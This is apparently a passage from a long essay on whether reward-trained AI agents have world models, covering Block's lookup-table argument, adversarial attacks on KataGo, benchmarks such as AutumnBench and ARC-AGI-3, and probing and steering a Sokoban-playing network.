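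Searle thinks this kind of talk makes belief too easy to have. He criticises the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that even a thermostat can have beliefs, and says that this result refutes any theory that leads to it. He argues that whether something has a mind can't depend on who is looking at it. Dennett could reply that people who choose to take the intentional stance still don't choose whether its predictions come true. A thermostat is also a marginal case, because anyone who knows how its switch works can predict everything it does without mentioning beliefs.

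Dennett objected to Block's machine in 1978, when he commented on an early version of the paper. According to Block, Dennett said that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required. Block's machine doesn't meet this condition. Block replied that the condition is about how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it to the definition of intelligence has accepted psychologism. That seems right about definitions, but Dennett could still treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, on the grounds that nothing we are likely to meet could behave so well without being intelligent.

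### Could reward fill the table?

A policy for a reward-trained system can take the same form as Block's machine. Suppose a learner receives one of ten possible observations at each step, and each run lasts 30 steps. A complete table needs an action for every sequence of observations that could occur. There are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two steps, and 10³⁰ of 30 steps. The longest histories alone therefore need 10³⁰ entries, and the shorter ones bring the total to about 1.11 × 10³⁰. (The table doesn't need to list the learner's own past actions, because the earlier entries determine them.)

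Each run reaches only one of the longest histories. At a billion runs per second, with no history repeated, visiting them all once would take about 32 trillion years, or more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Comparing two actions would take more than one visit.

Turing noticed a more general limit when he considered teaching machines by reward and punishment. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil roughly can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. A table entry that chooses between two actions contains one bit of information, so if no entry gave any clue to the others, filling the table would take at least 10³⁰ rewards or punishments.

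Real learners need far fewer instructions because the right actions follow patterns. A network with a million adjustable numbers can't hold 10³⁰ separate instructions, so the same numbers have to produce its actions in a vast range of histories. If it does well in histories that weren't in its training, it must have picked up some pattern that they share with the ones that were. That pattern may be a model of its surroundings or a crude rule that happens to work.

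These calculations don't apply when few histories occur. A table with one entry for each place in a small maze is easy to fill, and the value learner's two numbers are a table of this kind. A system might also memorise everything it needs for one building. So the size of the full table is a reason to test learners in many different conditions, where memorising would take too much storage.

### Proof and evidence

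If behaviour *entails* understanding, then nothing could behave in the right way without understanding. A single counterexample refutes this claim, even one that nobody could build. Block's machine would be impossibly large, but he says that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

The claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of understanding is weaker. To refute it, someone would have to show that systems without understanding are reasonably likely to produce the behaviour. The rule for updating odds makes the difference clear:

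odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of passing with understanding ÷ chance of passing without it)

Suppose an animal is equally likely to understand a task or to be guessing, and it then gets ten two-way choices right. An animal that understood the task would always get all ten right, while one that was guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. The odds that the animal understands the task are now 1,024 to 1.

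If the alternative to understanding is a complete table, the ratio in brackets is 1, because the table always passes too. No number of right answers can change the odds. We can dismiss the table only because it was extremely unlikely to exist in the first place. Block's case therefore leaves behaviour as good evidence in practice, but only if we know something about what could have produced it.

By the same rule, simple substitutes are a more serious problem than giant tables. The learner with four habits passes the usual version of the two-step task about as reliably as a map learner, so passing does little to distinguish them. Unlike Block's machine, the learner with four habits is easy to build, and an animal could easily become one.

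Searle accepts the weaker claim. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person over a large range of situations, and we knew nothing else about it, it would be rational and even irresistible to suppose that it had a mind. He would change his opinion if he learned that a program produced the behaviour. He attributes minds to apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar material to us. His argument therefore doesn't support dismissing behavioural evidence about rats.

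### How long does the test have to be?

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses the size of Block's machine to defend Turing's test. He accepts that the machine is logically possible and wouldn't be intelligent, but argues that a short conversation is enough to rule it out in practice.

His argument starts with sampling. Suppose a system could respond sensibly in less than half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks 100 of those conversations at random, the chance that the system responds sensibly in more than 75 of them is less than e⁻¹⁰⁰ᐟ¹⁶, or about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same 75% threshold, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A judge can therefore infer from a modest sample that the system has a general ability, with a known and very small risk of error.

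A table with that general ability has to cover at least half of the possible conversations. Shieber uses an estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of likely conversations doubles with each extra character. He then compares the table's size with estimates of how much information the universe can store.

| Assumed storage limit of the universe | Length of conversation at which the table no longer fits |
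|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰ bits, from work on quantum gravity | About 400 characters |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber's cruder estimate | About 670 characters, or 140 words |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, in case the estimate is far too low | About 4,000 characters, or 800 words |

At a normal speaking rate, 140 words take less than a minute. The learner's table, with ten possible observations at each step, grows tenfold with every step. At one bit per entry, a table for runs of more than 120 steps would not fit in a universe that held 10¹²⁰ bits.

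Block suggested that his machine's tapes might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the limit from quantum gravity holds however finely matter divides. He accepts that this doesn't affect Block's claim about logical possibility.

The judge's questions also have to be unpredictable. If the judge keeps to subjects that the program can handle, the conversation will look impressive but won't be evidence of general ability. Shieber points out that someone who only reads a transcript can't tell whether this happened. A video of an animal solving a problem has the same limitation if the viewer doesn't know how many other problems the animal failed or how it practised.

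Shieber's argument rules out memorising, but it doesn't rule out small programs that fail to understand. He assumes that a system with a general ability and no enormous table is intelligent. He says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed. The Chinese room is one candidate, because its rulebook could be a compact program.

Block had described other candidates, such as a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. Others do the same with your neurons or your psychological mechanisms. These machines solve the same equations over and over, so they may not need more storage as the conversation gets longer. Block thought they were arguably unintelligent, because they would be calculating what you would do when doing philosophy rather than doing philosophy themselves.

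This argument is less convincing than Block's case against the table. Shieber finds it hard to distinguish from Searle's, and says Block told him in 2002 that it goes too far. If your brain contains a map of your town, an accurate simulation of your neurons contains states with the same structure, and its answers depend on them. If using a matching structure is enough for having a world model, the simulation has one. Anyone who denies that it understands the town would need to add a requirement, such as consciousness or Searle's causal powers.

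### Does the table have a world model?

If the table does well enough at enough goals, it has a world model in the informational sense, because an investigator can recover the transition function from the actions it outputs.

However, each choice depends on very little of that information. When the learner reaches the junction, it looks up one entry, and it would make the same turn if someone erased all the others at that moment. The facts about the maze exist only in the pattern across many entries, which the learner never compares.

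Changing a single fact shows the same thing. Suppose an experimenter alters the map learner's record so that a left turn leads to the right arm. This one edit changes its choices for every goal that depends on that turn. The table also encodes the fact, but not in a single record that its choices use, so the experimenter would have to find and rewrite each affected entry to produce the same change.

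Searle complains that people use "information" in two ways. A person who does arithmetic processes information and knows what the numbers mean. A stomach processes information only in the sense that an observer can describe its inputs and outputs as information. The informational sense of "world model" is closer to the second use, because it can apply even when an observer does all the predicting.

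Total behaviour is a useful standard for behavioural research. Two systems with the same total behaviour have the same policy, so an investigator can recover the same information from either system's policy. Total behaviour can therefore establish whether a policy encodes the transition function, even if Block is right that it can't establish whether the system understands anything.

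## What have behavioural tests shown about reward-trained AI agents?

An animal can make only one first choice after each kind of change, but a program can make many, because a tester can save a copy and restore it. The tester changes one thing in the program's surroundings, records what it does, then restores the copy and changes something else. Researchers have tested trained programs this way, much as psychologists test animals for habits, first with video games and later with language models that choose actions.

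### Familiar games with one thing changed

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Ken Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a network by reward on the ordinary game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. One version raised the paddle slightly, and another put an unbreakable wall in front of the bricks. The network's scores fell sharply, although a person who could play the original would have little trouble with a higher paddle.

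A network's failure after the paddle is raised is weaker evidence that it lacks a world model than it seems, because raising the paddle changes the image the network receives as well as the game. A network that no longer recognised the paddle would fail even if it could predict the ball's movement perfectly.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues (2024) describe a clearer case in Pong. The computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. A reward-trained network had come to rely on the opponent's paddle, much as the learner in the maze follows the lamp, and it played badly when the experimenters hid the opponent. Its high score did not reveal this reliance.

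In 2025 Delfosse and another group of colleagues tested people and neural networks on simplified versions of many Atari games. People coped with the changes, but the scores of networks trained with several different algorithms dropped sharply.

### A Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. It plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

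The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It relied on one trick. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did nothing to save the ring until it was too late, though a strong human player would have seen the danger many moves earlier. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

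Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each repaired program.

| Repair | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that show the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. These figures don't apply to versions of KataGo trained since. But surviving the old attack proved little, so anyone who claims in 2026 to have fixed the problem has to show that the repaired program survives an attacker trained against it.

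### A missing model or a model with gaps?

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go as a transition function, so when it searches ahead it always computes the right position for any sequence of moves. It learned from reward how to judge whether a position is winning, and that judgement goes wrong when a group forms a ring. Almost every game of Go reaches positions that nobody has played before, and KataGo handles nearly all of them better than people do, so a gap in its knowledge seems a much better explanation for this failure than a complete lack of knowledge.

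People have gaps in their understanding too. In experiments that Michael McCloskey and colleagues published in 1980, students drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. They had presumably watched balls move all their lives, but many drew a path that kept curving, when the ball would go straight. Nobody concluded from these mistakes that the students had no model of moving objects.

The comparison with people is also biased against KataGo in one way, because the attacker played a huge number of practice games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can search a person for weaknesses like that, because the person would get tired and remember the last game, so people may have many more blind spots than anyone has found.

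But the attempts at repair suggest that the gap was not small. Someone who understood why a ring can be captured would recognise other rings in danger, whereas the retrained programs seem mainly to have learned the examples they were shown. The Pong network, by contrast, failed across the whole game once the opponent stopped following the ball, because its rule worked only while the opponent did so.

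### Tests borrowed from animal research

The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and see-through barriers. Its designers adapted tasks for it from experiments on animals and children. For example, a test of *object permanence* checks whether an agent acts as if an object still exists when out of sight. Food rolls behind a barrier, and the agent has to retrieve it.

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from a 2019 competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the programs did much worse than the children at taking detours, finding food by ruling out other places, and going after food that had disappeared from view. Both groups did badly at using tools, so the tool tasks did little to distinguish them.

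A program could pass a simple object permanence test with the rule "keep going towards the last place you saw food". To detect this, a tester can block the direct path so that the agent has to turn away from the food before reaching it. But an agent that fails this harder test may remember the food and be bad at detours, so the tester also needs to try the same detour with the food in plain view. If the agent fails only when the food is hidden, its difficulty is probably with hidden objects.

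### Exploring first and answering later

In all of these tests, the agent had trained for the same kind of reward. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tried to measure what an agent learns about its surroundings when it explores without reward. In their method, WorldTest, the agent first explores with no time limit and can reset everything to the start at any time. It then faces a task in the same surroundings or an altered version of them, and only this second phase is scored.

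They used the method to build AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds on coloured grids. Some resemble arcade games, while others imitate things like growing plants. Each world comes with three tasks:

- The agent watches a sequence with part of the grid hidden and picks the correct final picture from six options.
- One rule of the world changes at some point, and the agent has to identify the moment when it did.
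- The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

The second task resembles contingency degradation experiments with rats, because the agent can notice a change only by comparing current outcomes with past ones.

| System | All tasks | Hidden picture | Rule change | Reaching an arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
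| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random choices | | 16.7% | | 39.9% |

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th-percentile score among the twenty people who attempted each problem, not the average of all 517 participants. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile because some participants made little effort. A problem would count as solved even if only five of the twenty people solved it, whereas each model had a single attempt. The gap between people and models is probably real, but a typical person would score lower than 90.2%.

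The last column of the table shows that an agent pressing keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the required arrangement more often than every model except Claude Opus 4.6. This is not a strict comparison, because some of the models may have stopped sooner. Still, success at this task is weak evidence of a world model in worlds where random actions can also succeed.

Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, and it scored worse than people on all three kinds of task. For the arrangement task it searched only ten moves ahead, so it couldn't find longer plans. A program can therefore have a perfect model of a world and still fail the test because it doesn't use the model well enough.

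Some of the failures came from how the agents explored. People spent about an eighth of their distinct actions on resetting and another eighth on doing nothing, while every model spent less than 7% on the two combined. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, perhaps with one change to see what difference it made.

In one grid world, Claude 4 Sonnet noted that the "left" key moved a blue square right and the other three arrow keys moved it left. In the test phase, the square moved even when no key was pressed. That world has random behaviour, so the square had probably been moving on its own all along. An obvious test would have been to watch it for a while without pressing any keys.

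### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harder benchmark of the same kind. It has 135 small games on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player gets no instructions, not even on how to win. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation kept 110 of the games private so that nobody could train on them.

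The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level. A system that completes every level of every game but takes five times as many actions as the baseline scores only 4% overall. A very low score could therefore mean that a system never worked out the games or that it worked them out slowly.

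When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, compared with 39.9% on AutumnBench. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Any conclusion about what language models can't do that relied on the spring scores was therefore out of date after about six months. The AutumnBench results don't include Astra, so the gap there may also have narrowed.

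The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The baseline for each level counts only people who finished that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

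Some of the models' difficulty may come from how the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games, rewrote five of the public games as short strings of characters. In these versions, people no longer had an advantage over models in the number of steps they took. However, some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the rewritten games do not have exactly the same logic.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence that failures were not always due to perception. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its task, though it received the same kind of grid both times. The harness's designers had built it around a few of the public games, and in a different game the model scored 0% with and without it.

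### Which system took the test?

A harness can change a model's score even when it contains no advice about the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping the model's earlier reasoning and summarising long histories.

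| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI explained in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly, that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. The model could see its recent moves and the short notes it had written, but it had to work out the game again each turn. This may be why reasoning effort makes so much difference in the first column and hardly any in the second.

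TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. That is a good reason to name the harness when quoting the score. But the title goes too far, because the harness and the model both contributed. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's 99.9% on harder ones.

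Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another criticism, that such scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. But as ARC Prize describes it, the adapter changes what the model can remember and adds no strategy for the games.

The two scores therefore belong to different systems that share a network. One consists of the network and the notes it writes for itself, and the other also has a working memory of its own reasoning. Memory made a similar difference to the blind navigation network. The adapter score is more relevant to whether a system can build a model of an unfamiliar game, since researchers wouldn't erase a rat's memory after each step when testing it. The Standard score is better for comparing companies and for finding out how well a model performs with only its notes.

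ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not prove general intelligence, and that the games are closed worlds whose rules always give the same result. Readers also can't tell from the score how much Astra had practised on similar games. ARC Prize had previously found signs of such practice in Google's Gemini 3, which used the correct number codes for colours in a test on an earlier benchmark although nobody had given it the codes.

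### Making a simulator and ignoring one

Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. They list where objects are, what each control does and which steps come next, in a shorthand that Astra made up for each game. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third harness, where it could write and run programs, Astra wrote simulations of the games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

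A program that predicts what the guards will do is a world model in use if the agent uses those predictions to choose its route. The model belongs to the network and its tools together, so it doesn't show that the network has a similar model inside it. Notes are weaker evidence, because an agent can write down a correct rule and then ignore it. A tester could check whether the agent uses a note by changing it, for example by swapping two controls, and seeing whether the next action changes to match.

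Earlier agents often made poor use of a world model even when they were given one. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models that process both images and text, including GPT-5 and versions of Llama and Qwen. The tasks included Sokoban and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of its surroundings and see the result.

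Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT family, the larger models used it less than the smaller ones. Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on average when the copy was available. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents' difficulty deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

The agents may have held back from simulating because, in the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of their limited turns, just as a real one does. An agent that simulated every move would have half as many turns left for acting. People also relied less on a model in the two-step task when planning didn't increase their reward. But the loss of turns doesn't explain why agents misread the predictions they did ask for.

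These agents were in much the same position as the value learner with a recorder attached. Astra's simulations suggest that newer models may be better at this, but nobody has reported Astra's results on Qian's tasks.

### What did reward contribute?

Language-model agents first learned to predict text, including descriptions of games, explanations of how objects move and a great deal of computer code. Reward training came later and shaped a network that had already learned much of this. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is therefore evidence about what the whole training process can produce, and doesn't show what reward could have produced by itself.

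A little evidence comes from systems that learned more directly from reward. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a July 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3. The best AI system in the preview was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network that used reinforcement learning and scored 12.58%. The preview came before the final set of games, so this score isn't comparable with later ones, but the result does show that a system could make some progress at such games without being a language model.

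A company could isolate the effect of reward by testing copies of the same network saved before and after reward training. If only the later copy could work out new games, reward would have added something important, but it might have done so by teaching the network to use knowledge it already had from text.

### Equal scores and different processes

Cherep and colleagues argue that testers should study how agents act as well as whether they succeed. They ask the reader to imagine two negotiators who get the same discount for a client. The first finds out what the other side cares about, and the second makes threats. Anyone who recorded only the discount would rate them equally.

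In 2021, Tim Seyde and colleagues restricted a robot controller so that it could only turn each motor fully on or fully off. It earned about as much reward in simulation as ordinary controllers, but driving a real robot that way could damage it.

These cases support using more detailed behavioural tests, because a score leaves out most of what a system did. Behaviour could still distinguish the systems, since the negotiators say different things and the controllers send different commands. Block's list of conversations is a harder problem because it could match an intelligent speaker word for word.

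Cherep and colleagues also repeat a warning from animal research that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent. For example, it would have been partly wrong to conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 scores that the model couldn't learn the games, because it learned them much better once it could remember its own reasoning.

### What makes a test discriminating?

A pass is stronger evidence of a world model when systems without one rarely pass. In AutumnBench's arrangement task, random actions succeed about 40% of the time. If a system with a good model would succeed 90% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that it has such a model, rather than acting randomly, by only 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. ARC-AGI-3's designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, so solving one level is very strong evidence against random play, though random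 play is rarely the most plausible alternative to having a model.

The results above suggest several things that a tester should do:

- Build the most plausible rival and give it the same test. For Pong, this would be a program that follows the opponent's paddle.
- Change something that was constant in training, choose a change for which the rival and a system with a model would act differently, and record the first response before the system can learn from it.
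- Include a matching version with the same unfamiliar picture or the same difficult movements, but where the system doesn't need the model. This would show whether the Breakout network could still find its paddle.
- Make several unrelated changes and report each result separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
- Keep the test private, and find out as much as possible about what the system has practised.
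- State what memory, tools and number of attempts the system had. If people take the test too, give them similar conditions and report how much they varied.

When a system fails, the tester can supply one thing it may have lacked and run the test again. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol its earlier reasoning raised its score, so part of its problem was memory. A program given the exact rules of AutumnBench's worlds still scored below humans, so those tasks require more than a correct model. This method works better with programs than with animals because the tester can add one part and leave everything else unchanged.

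## What does examining a system's internals add?

Anyone with full access to a program can record every number inside it as it runs and change any of them to see what happens. Researchers used this access to find out whether a program that plays the puzzle game Sokoban plans its moves. In their version, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

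Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the program's design in 2019. The program is a neural network whose memory has the same grid layout as the board, and it repeats its calculation several times before each move. Its designers did not build in a component for predicting the effects of its moves. A model-free algorithm adjusted its connections to increase the reward it earned.

### Why good play left the question open

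In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this design on 900,000 puzzles. After 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of puzzles it had not seen. It can't have memorised their solutions, but it could have learned many rules of thumb, such as "don't push a box into a corner".

The network also solves more of the hard puzzles if the experimenters make it stand still for a few moves at the start. The extra rounds of calculation would help a system that plans, but they might also help a network that only judges the position, because each round combines information from neighbouring squares. Networks of this design have played Sokoban better than MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, but this doesn't settle whether they plan, because good rules of thumb can beat a planner.

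Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for evidence that it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. They did not require a separate world model, because that requirement would have excluded the network by definition.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

They guessed that the network would record two facts about each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it does so again before the puzzle ends. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it does. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. For example, if the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right onto a target, the second fact is "right" for both the box's present square and the next one.

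The researchers could fill in the correct values only after watching the agent finish a puzzle. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activity. The memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. The simplest probe computes five weighted sums of one square's 32 numbers, one for each possible value, and picks the value with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it can't do much calculation of its own.

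For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board, which shows only where the walls, boxes, targets and agent are. A probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares, so the researchers scored each of the five values separately and averaged the results. On this scale a perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers "never" scores at most 0.2. The averages below come from their published scores for the middle layer.

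| What the probe reads | Where the agent will step | Where boxes will go |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nine squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Nine squares of the network's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A probe that reads one square of the raw board is a weak baseline, because that square shows nothing about the walls and targets nearby. Reading nine squares helped the raw-board probes a lot and the memory probes very little, as did reading larger areas. The network had apparently combined information from across the board and stored the result for each square at that square. This is close to Li and colleagues' condition for a learned model, that no equally simple function could compute it from the input.

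### How the plan changes

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They could then watch the routes develop after each round of calculation. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met. Several routes could grow at once.

Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work. Suppose each step of a route has three possible continuations. A search from one end must consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes of ten steps. Two searches that meet in the middle must consider only 3⁵ + 3⁵, or 486, routes of five steps. The network also has to find a connection quickly, before it makes a move it can't undo, although it doesn't list routes one by one as a conventional program would.

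The routes also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one puzzle the network's first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few rounds later the route changed to a longer one that left the corridor open. In other puzzles two boxes had routes to the same target, and then one box's route changed to lead to a different target. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five published examples and kept the old route in the other two.

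Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" that a route won't work. Their evidence is that one set of arrows replaced another, in puzzles they had designed to make this easy to see. A rule that weakens any route leading to an occupied target could produce some of these changes, but such a rule would itself be a simple way of evaluating a plan. The more useful question is therefore how far ahead the agent evaluates its plans.

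They tested this with puzzles in which a corridor had one target at its entrance and a box and a second target at its far end. The agent started beside another box, which it could push straight onto the entrance target for an immediate reward, but doing so would seal the corridor. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the network needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. (The paper gives the second length as 4 in one place, but as 6 where it describes the puzzles.) This is what one would expect if the network were searching back along the corridor at a steady speed. The evidence is purely behavioural, though the researchers might not have thought of the test without a hypothesis about the network's internals.

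### Steering the network

The probes show that the network encodes its future route, but not that it uses this information to choose its moves. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the memory while the network was playing. If g stands for the 32 numbers at a square and w for the probe's 32 weights for "never", the probe's score for "never" is the weighted sum w·g. The experimenters added w to g, which changes the score to:

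w·(g + w) = w·g + w·w

Since w·w is positive, the probe always becomes more confident that the agent will never use that square, but this does not guarantee any effect on the agent.

In one set of 200 puzzles, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. The experimenters added "never" to squares on the short path and a direction to the first square of the long one. A second set offered a short and a long path for a box. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long path, which it would not normally take. As a control, the experimenters made changes of similar size in random directions.

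| Layer changed | Agent took the long path | Same, random change | Box took the long route | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disrupting the short route leaves only one other way to finish. Their success also varied greatly between random directions. This makes the result for boxes in the first layer the least convincing of the six. The results for the agent's path are the most convincing, because the success rate was at least 90% in every layer.

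Getting a network to turn left by strengthening "left" would be weak evidence that it plans. Raising the T-maze value learner's number for a left turn would have the same effect, and that learner has no record of where the turn leads. In the Sokoban experiment, however, the experimenters marked only the first square of the long route, and the network had to work out the rest. In the published examples, its decoded plan changed to a complete longer route, including squares that nobody had edited, as one would expect if the network were using the edit to build a plan.

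Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of the network saved early in its training. The versions that encoded the two facts more clearly also gained more from thinking time. This fits their account, but many things improve together during training, so the interventions are better evidence that one causes the other.

### How widely such planning occurs

The network's design made planning in Sokoban easier to learn and to detect. Its memory already had a place for every square, and boxes and targets are obvious points to search from. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead, but did not investigate whether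 it plans more generally.

In 2025 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out how a Sokoban network of Guez's design extends its routes. They reported that small filters in the network lengthen a route forwards or backwards, and that the strength of the activity determines which of several competing routes the network keeps. The filters work as a simple transition function, because they encode the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square that way. The network resembles a textbook planner in some respects, but unlike one, it seems to handle each box separately rather than keep a unified picture of the board.

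### What probes can get wrong

A powerful enough probe can compute a fact that the network never computed. For example, if the digging learner's network had only copied the learner's starting side and turn, a probe that can multiply could still find which arm the learner is in, but a probe limited to weighted sums could not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes that read only the input. Richens and colleagues warn that whenever someone trains a probe with the right answers, the world model might be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

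The opposite mistake is also possible, because a simple probe can miss a fact that the network stores in an unexpected form. Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Weighted sums could not recover which squares held black pieces and which held white, though more complex probes could. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that weighted sums do work when used to identify whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

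Bush and colleagues relied on a similar choice of terms. To test whether the Sokoban network stores a list of its next ten moves, they trained probes on its whole memory. These probes did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. They say this falsifies the idea, but strictly it is evidence only against a list that can be read using weighted sums. The result does show that their method can give a negative answer, which makes their positive result more credible.

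Interventions help determine whether a system uses the information it contains. In the experiments with blind navigation networks, the researchers transplanted a whole memory without having to decide in advance what any part of it meant. They learned that the memory improved the second network's routes, but less about which facts in it were responsible. Editing a few squares can be more specific, but it risks putting the network into a state it would never reach by itself. If the network then behaves strangely, the cause might be damage from the edit.

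### Do interventions assume what they are meant to prove?

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Researchers who change an agent's internal record of the world usually count it as a world model only if the agent then acts consistently, as though the world itself had changed. But according to the theorem about agents that adapt to changed surroundings, an agent that behaves well enough under such changes must have a causal model. Requiring this behaviour therefore means assuming that the agent already has a causal model, so using it to show that the agent has one "risks circular reasoning".

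The objection is sound if the researcher assumes that the agent will respond consistently. But in a well-run experiment the researcher predicts the response and then tests the prediction, which can fail. For boxes in the first layer of the Sokoban network, it failed in 44% of attempts. If consistent behaviour implies a model, as the theorem suggests, then observing that behaviour is evidence of the model. An argument isn't circular just because its premises imply its conclusion, as long as someone can check the premises separately.

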